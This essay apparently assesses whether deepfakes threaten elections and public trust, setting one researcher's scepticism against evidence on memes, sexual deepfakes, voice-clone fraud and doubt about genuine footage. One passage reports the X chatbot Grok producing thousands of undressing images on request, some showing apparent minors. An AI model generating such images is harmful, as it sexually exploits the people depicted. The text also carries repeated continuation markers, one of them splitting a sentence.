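At least one politician, Thomas Massie, thinks a deepfake worked. Massie, a Republican congressman from Kentucky, lost his race in 2026 after opponents used an AI-generated advertisement against him. He later said on television that it was "very effective on the boomers", according to The Fulcrum. A defeated candidate has a reason to blame a fake, and his remark doesn't show how many votes he lost because of it. But a single national result can hide different effects in different places and age groups.

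*What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes survey results that researchers discussed in Washington days before the vote. Election officials, however, were mainly concerned about whether AI gives accurate information about elections and whether AI content might undermine public trust in the process. A loss of trust could do lasting damage without changing who wins, so the midterm results would not reveal it.

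### Evidence from experiments

Experiments can test more directly whether deepfakes fool people and change their opinions. Utah Valley University published one in June 2026 that compared reactions to real and deepfake media. It found that 58.7% of participants thought the deepfake was real and 16.4% identified it as fake. Opinions changed by similar amounts whether people saw the real version or the fake. The deepfakes scored at least as high as the real videos for credibility, according to KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media*.

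Three years earlier, Carlyon argued that people were good at spotting fakes. He cited research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which participants put the chance that a deepfake of Vladimir Putin was artificial at 70%, while the best detection software put it at 8%. People did better because they could ask whether Putin would talk like that. The two experiments used different clips and measures, so they don't show exactly how much has changed, but the Utah result makes it hard to rely on viewers' judgement now.

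It also counts against Scheirer's broader statement that realistic deepfakes fail to influence viewers, but it doesn't contradict his claim about elections. People in an experiment watch what the researchers give them, without a rival campaign, a news report or a friend to tell them it is fake. They don't vote afterwards, and any change in their opinions may reverse before election day.

The Utah researchers compared deepfakes with real video, while the earlier research that WashU describes compared them with other kinds of fake news and found them no more deceptive. Both results can be true, since a deepfake may persuade people as well as a genuine recording does, and a false headline may fool just as many. In that case, Scheirer is right that realism makes a fake only slightly more deceptive, but only because people are easy to fool without it.

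## Where the harm lies, according to Scheirer and to those who warn of deepfakes

If crude fakes can fool people about as well as realistic ones, they deserve at least as much attention, and Scheirer thinks they deserve more. When his book came out, he told the University of Notre Dame that "obviously fake content is getting way more traction" online, which he found "more concerning" than the prospect of a perfect fake. He said a meme can be funny and still have a dangerous message. Those who warn of deepfakes worry more about sexual images, fraud and the loss of trust in genuine evidence.

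### Obvious fakes with a serious message

Scheirer's main American example is Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, which he says chose to "bombard the American public with clearly fake visual disinformation". He told IEEE Spectrum that the campaign's parody-like memes were "so successful" because its staff understood what was already popular online.

Scheirer dismisses deepfakes partly because they have not changed an election, but he offers no evidence that the 2016 memes won votes, and nobody has shown that they changed an election either. The memes' popularity is a good reason to study them, but it is a lower standard than the one he applies to deepfakes.

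Other researchers share his concern. Brookings, a US think tank, warned before the 2024 election that people had downplayed AI memes because the humour hides hateful messages. Dartmouth's *How AI-Generated Cartoons Reshaped Taiwan’s 2024 Protests* (2026) describes a study of cute AI images that partisans used to attack their opponents.

Scheirer also blames the news media. The hacker Chris Goggans learned decades ago that outsiders would pay attention to a fake story if it was sensational and looked plausible to people without technical knowledge. Scheirer sees the same method behind QAnon. He says an extreme message with "the veneer of being plausible" gets enormous attention, especially from mainstream media. So some fakes do need a degree of realism. In 2025, according to WBUR, Fox News at first covered AI-generated videos about food stamps as if they were real. It probably wouldn't have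 done so if they had been obvious cartoons.

Iran's propaganda during its 2026 war with the United States and Israel fits his account better. Coda Story describes a stream of AI videos that spread through Iranian embassy accounts on X, the Russian broadcaster RT and disaffected Trump supporters. Some used Lego figures or the online humour of the American right. Others showed Trump and the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, worshipping the demon god Baal. The videos were not made to look real, and Coda Story argues that covert fakes were becoming less and less useful to Iran.

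But Iran still used deception. Brookings cites a report that traced a coordinated deepfake campaign to the Iranian government, with identical videos and captions posted at synchronized times. Coda Story judges the mocking videos a success mainly by how far they spread and how people on social media received them, but neither measure shows that the videos changed anyone's view of the war.

An obviously fake picture can also deceive people about where it came from. In *People Are Generating a Flood of Fake News About Trump*, Novak (2026) describes social media users who take the strange AI images that Trump posts and make them slightly stranger. Most people who see the new versions never realize that Trump didn't post them.

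A White House post from January 2026 is harder for Scheirer to explain. It used an image of the arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a Minneapolis activist, altered to darken her skin and make her appear to be sobbing when she had been calm. When reporters asked about it, a White House spokesman replied, "The memes will continue." In Fortune's *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'* (2026), David Rand of Cornell University said that calling the image a meme looked like an attempt to pass it off as a joke. The government had realistically altered an image of an actual event and then used the word "meme" as an excuse. The truth came out quickly, as Scheirer would predict, but the White House stood by the post.

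### The early-warning system

In 2020, Scheirer, Weninger and Michael Yankoski, then a doctoral student in theology and peace studies, previewed their early-warning system for finding this kind of material. According to Notre Dame's Kroc Institute, they wanted it to detect "emerging malicious trends" on social media before these led to violence or disrupted an election. In Indonesia, it found memes in which supporters of the president, Joko Widodo, portrayed the other side as prone to violence. Supporters of his rival, Prabowo, shared memes that made secular politicians look hostile to Islam.

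*MEWS* (Ford, Yankoski and colleagues, 2022) describes a test version of the system. Weninger co-wrote the paper, but Scheirer did not. Local media organizations supply keywords, which the software uses to collect images and video from Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and Telegram. It picks out the faces, objects and text in each image and marks probable edits. It then links images that share any of these elements. One edited photo from Indonesia showed Prabowo next to a person with a hammer and sickle added to their shirt. The researchers treat a new manipulation that spreads quickly as a sign of a disinformation campaign.

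In its study of Indonesian memes, the lab had already grouped images by matching small patches. Theisen and colleagues took a random tenth of the images and searched the whole collection for the 100 best matches to each. Two pictures with nothing in common can end up in the same group if both resemble a third. The software processed about 10,000 images an hour, so two million would take more than eight days on a single computer.

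The software cannot interpret the pictures. One Indonesian group contained images with the false claim that a truck had run over a man, along with a fact-checker's image debunking it. Ford and colleagues therefore leave the judgement to fact-checkers, journalists, human rights monitors and possibly government officials. Scheirer's own account of satire suggests that these people will make mistakes. A successful joke is also a new, altered image that spreads quickly, and he thinks outsiders often misread such jokes.

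Scheirer later co-authored *An Avalanche of Images on Telegram Preceded Russia's Full-Scale Invasion of Ukraine* (Theisen, Yankoski and colleagues, 2024), a study of whether images surge before a war. The team collected 5.3 million posts from 989 Russian bloggers who write about the conflict. The bloggers began posting much more on February 4, 2022, nearly three weeks before the invasion. Images from the weeks around the invasion also showed more signs of editing than images from the same weeks a year earlier or later. Experts examined 362 of the 1,988 groups of images and judged 33 to be politically important.

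Weninger called such floods of propaganda "precursors to an eruption of violence", according to the AAU, an association of universities. The study makes a weaker claim, since the researchers did not assess whether anyone had coordinated the posts. They also looked at only one invasion, so they cannot say how often images surge without a war following. The bloggers already had plenty to write about, because Russia had been massing troops on the border for months.

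In the study, Scheirer and his co-authors write that "manipulated but highly realistic images" of opponents engaged in violence are much more effective than substantiated claims in text. This suggests that realism can make a fake more effective, which is hard to reconcile with Scheirer's claim about realism. The passage doesn't directly contradict his book, though, because it compares images with text and not with crude memes.

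Other groups are working on similar tools. Researchers at the USC Information Sciences Institute have a system for predicting which false stories on Telegram will reach more mainstream platforms. They say that even a few days' warning would give fact-checkers time to prepare a reply.

The early-warning work is consistent with Scheirer's view of deepfakes, since Ford and colleagues also expect disinformation to consist more of "low-effort memes" and misleading photos than of sophisticated deepfakes. The work is harder to reconcile with his cheerful tone about the internet, which he calls "a really great creative engine", because people who build a system to warn of violence must think some memes are dangerous. His reassurance is about realistic fakes, and a reader who sees only the headline "Stop Worrying About Deepfakes" could easily miss that.

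### Sexual deepfakes

A sexual deepfake can do harm even if everyone who sees it knows it is fake. Cardiff University notes that face-swapped pornography treats women as interchangeable, even though it doesn't convince anyone that the actresses had sex on film. The Annenberg School for Communication's *What Is Deepfake Porn and Why Is It Thriving* adds that the makers often seem to want to silence and shame the women they target.

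Most of the early deepfake videos were pornographic. Farid (2025) says in *This Month in Generative AI* that putting a person into a sexual image once took thousands of pictures of them but now takes one. Anyone with a photo online can therefore become a victim. On with Kara Swisher's *Deepfake abuse panel, featuring Laurie Segall* (2026) cited a survey in which one in eight teenagers personally knew a victim.

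Around New Year 2026, users of X used Grok, the site's built-in chatbot, for this purpose on a large scale. The research group AI Forensics analysed 20,000 images that Grok created between December 25 and January 1, according to the CSE Institute. Common words in the requests were "remove", "bikini" and "clothing". About 2% of the images, or roughly 400, showed people who appeared to be minors, some of them under five. Users could post the images directly on X.

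Scheirer has said very little about this harm. He supports state laws against deepfake pornography, but he doesn't mention the subject in his interviews with Nautilus and IEEE Spectrum. The closest he comes is a remark to IEEE Spectrum about retouched fashion photos and body image. He said this concern had not resonated as much as political manipulation, although "it's the same issue when you think about it."

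Those who warn of deepfakes have a much stronger case here, and Scheirer's own approach supports them. He wants to judge a fake by its message, and the message of a sexual deepfake is plainly harmful. His advice to concentrate on popular fakes is less useful, because an image that circulates only within one school can do serious harm, as can a widely seen one like the sexual deepfake of the singer Taylor Swift that had 47 million views on X in January 2024, according to Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics.

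### Fraud by impersonation

Scheirer doesn't mention fraud in his interviews about the book, and he has no known public position on scams that use cloned voices. Farid considers these scams a major danger and says 15 seconds of someone's speech can be enough to copy their voice. In Hong Kong, a finance worker paid $25 million to criminals who used deepfakes to pose as the company's chief financial officer on a video call. A bank in the United Arab Emirates lost $35 million after a call from someone using an AI copy of a company director's voice.

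It is hard to say how much money people lose to deepfake scams in total. Farid cites FBI figures of more than 4.2 million fraud reports and over $50.5 billion in losses since 2020, but these cover fraud of every kind. The FBI says a growing portion comes from deepfake scams but gives no figure for it. Farid also has a commercial interest, because he co-founded a company that sells tools for detecting fake callers.

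Realism matters in this kind of fraud because a clerk who notices that a voice is artificial will not send the money. Lyu (2025) argues in *2026 will be the year you get fooled by a deepfake* that voice cloning has crossed the "indistinguishable threshold", meaning that listeners can no longer tell a cloned voice from the real one.

Witnesses, on whom Scheirer's argument relies, offer only partial protection. In 2023 a mother received a call from what sounded like her terrified teenage daughter, and a supposed kidnapper demanded $50,000. She phoned her husband and learned that the girl was safe at home. The scam failed because the mother could reach someone who knew the truth, but scammers pressure victims to pay before checking.

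### Doubt about genuine evidence

Deepfakes can also make people doubt things that really happened. Chesney and Citron call one form of this the liar's dividend. As ThinkND's *News, Fake News, and Deep Fakes. How Do We Know What’s True?* (2025) explains, wrongdoers can cast doubt on what they did by claiming the evidence may not be authentic. For example, a politician caught on video taking a bribe can say the video is a deepfake. This excuse becomes more believable as deepfakes improve, and the politician doesn't have to make a deepfake to use it.

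Scheirer's evidence that deceptive deepfakes are rare therefore doesn't answer the concern about the liar's dividend. A better reply would be that warnings about deepfakes make the problem worse, because people who keep hearing that no video can be trusted will find it easier to dismiss a real one.

During the Iran war, Grok's replies to users labelled genuine videos of Netanyahu as deepfakes, which fuelled rumours about his whereabouts. The effect was similar to a liar's dividend, although the mistake came from a chatbot and not from someone trying to escape blame. Brookings also reports that some open-source investigators, who study public images and data, used supposed AI detectors to dismiss authentic pictures of the war.

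Brookings measured the growth of such disputes through Community Notes, the system X users use to add corrections to posts. The share of notes that mentioned AI rose from 1.5% at the time of the 2024 US election to between 7% and 8% by early 2026. Users may have wrongly labeled real videos as fake in some of these notes, so the share is a better measure of suspicion than of how common deepfakes are.

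Rini makes a more general argument about trust, which is that recordings keep testimony honest. This depends on recordings being independent of testimony. Someone who watches a recording can notice things that the person filming missed, and doesn't have to take anyone's word for what happened. If realistic fakes became common, viewers would have to trust whoever made the recording, so the recording would be little better than another person's word.

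A reply from Cardiff University draws on the history of faked photography. American illustrated newspapers routinely altered pictures in the 1880s and 1890s, so if Rini were right, their readers should have stopped trusting news photographs in general. Instead, according to the historian Andie Tucher, photographers debated which changes were acceptable and established norms against faking. This helped to create the profession of photojournalism.

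The reply is convincing for newspapers but less so for social media. A news photographer caught faking a picture could lose a job and a reputation, while someone posting anonymously on X has little to lose. The same history also includes a successful deception by the photographer Eugène Appert. In the 1870s he hired actors to stage atrocities by the Paris Commune, a short-lived revolutionary government, and pasted other people's heads onto their bodies. Cardiff University says the pictures seem to have convinced much of the French public, even though many Parisians had lived through the events. This is evidence against Scheirer's view that witnesses make it nearly impossible to rewrite a public event.

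Farid has become more pessimistic. In July 2026 he said that he no longer trusts his own eyes to spot deepfakes, according to Iowa Public Radio. In October, CBS News reported his estimate that half of widely viewed online content is fake, but the estimate has no known count or method behind it. For now it is an expert's impression, much like Scheirer's view that most fakes are creative. Both could be right if half of what people see is fake and most of that is entertainment.

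People may still be able to learn to spot some fakes. Yildirim (2026), in *Scientists Think This Is the Best Way to Detect AI Slop Imagery*, describes an experiment at the Australian National University that trained people to recognize AI-generated faces by six characteristics. In some cases, participants reached "near-perfect accuracy". But the experiment used images of faces, not video, and newer generators may not leave these clues.

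The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which published *Meme Warfare*, has since published much graver warnings. Drollette (2026), in *Disinformation as a multiplier of existential threat*, describes a growing distrust of evidence and expertise and introduces three scenarios by the analyst Herb Lin in which AI contributes to nuclear escalation. The scenarios are hypothetical, and Cardiff University criticizes early warnings about deepfakes for relying on hypothetical cases. However, the lack of a disaster so far offers little reassurance, because even one could be catastrophic and leaders may have only minutes to decide.

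### Remedies

Scheirer mainly wants people to expect something different from the internet. He says companies sold it in the 1990s as an "information superhighway", a kind of worldwide database of facts. He prefers the media theorist Marshall McLuhan's vision of a network where people share the products of their imagination. People who expect to find stories there should be less alarmed by fakes. Scheirer also asks whether people will tell their stories "in a virtuous way", and whether the fault lies with the technology or with those who misuse it.

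This approach leaves much of the work to individuals. Russell (2026), in *Who Bears the Costs of Fake AI Images and Misinformation Online?*, calls AI misinformation a systemic problem and describes research on the limits and drawbacks of responding with constant scepticism. One likely drawback is that sceptical people will also doubt genuine footage. Different expectations would not help the women Grok undressed in pictures, and an appeal to virtue is unlikely to stop the users who asked for the images.

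His advice to focus on popular fakes is more practical, though Yankoski and colleagues accept that systems for finding disinformation in pictures, video and audio will be hard to build.

Labelling rules are more controversial. In an August 2026 article about watermarks in AI-generated text, Mike Masnick of the technology site Techdirt argued that the European Union's AI Act was aimed at a threat that "never really materialized", and that its burden would fall mainly on people who use AI properly. Labels would also do little about the fakes that worry Scheirer most, because viewers can already tell that a Lego Trump is not real.

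Labels are more useful on realistic clips, but people who want to deceive can remove them. X says it will suspend creators from its revenue-sharing program for 90 days if they post AI-generated war videos without saying so. X relies on metadata, which users can strip out, and on Community Notes, which rarely become visible. Brookings wants platforms to do more moderation themselves during a crisis, because platforms can't control how many volunteers write notes.

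Provenance records are better suited to proving that something is real. Farid supports Content Credentials, a standard for attaching a record of a file's origin and editing history, and he advises an industry group that promotes it. A missing record doesn't prove that a clip is fake, but a photographer who has a record can show where a picture came from, which makes the picture harder for a liar to dismiss.

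The two sides agree most about laws on sexual deepfakes. By early 2024 at least ten US states had banned AI-generated pornography of people who had not consented, but there was no federal law. In 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish such images and requires platforms to remove them when a victim asks. Grok users created their images months after the Act became law. The *On with Kara Swisher* panel therefore also discussed how to hold platforms responsible for enabling the abuse.
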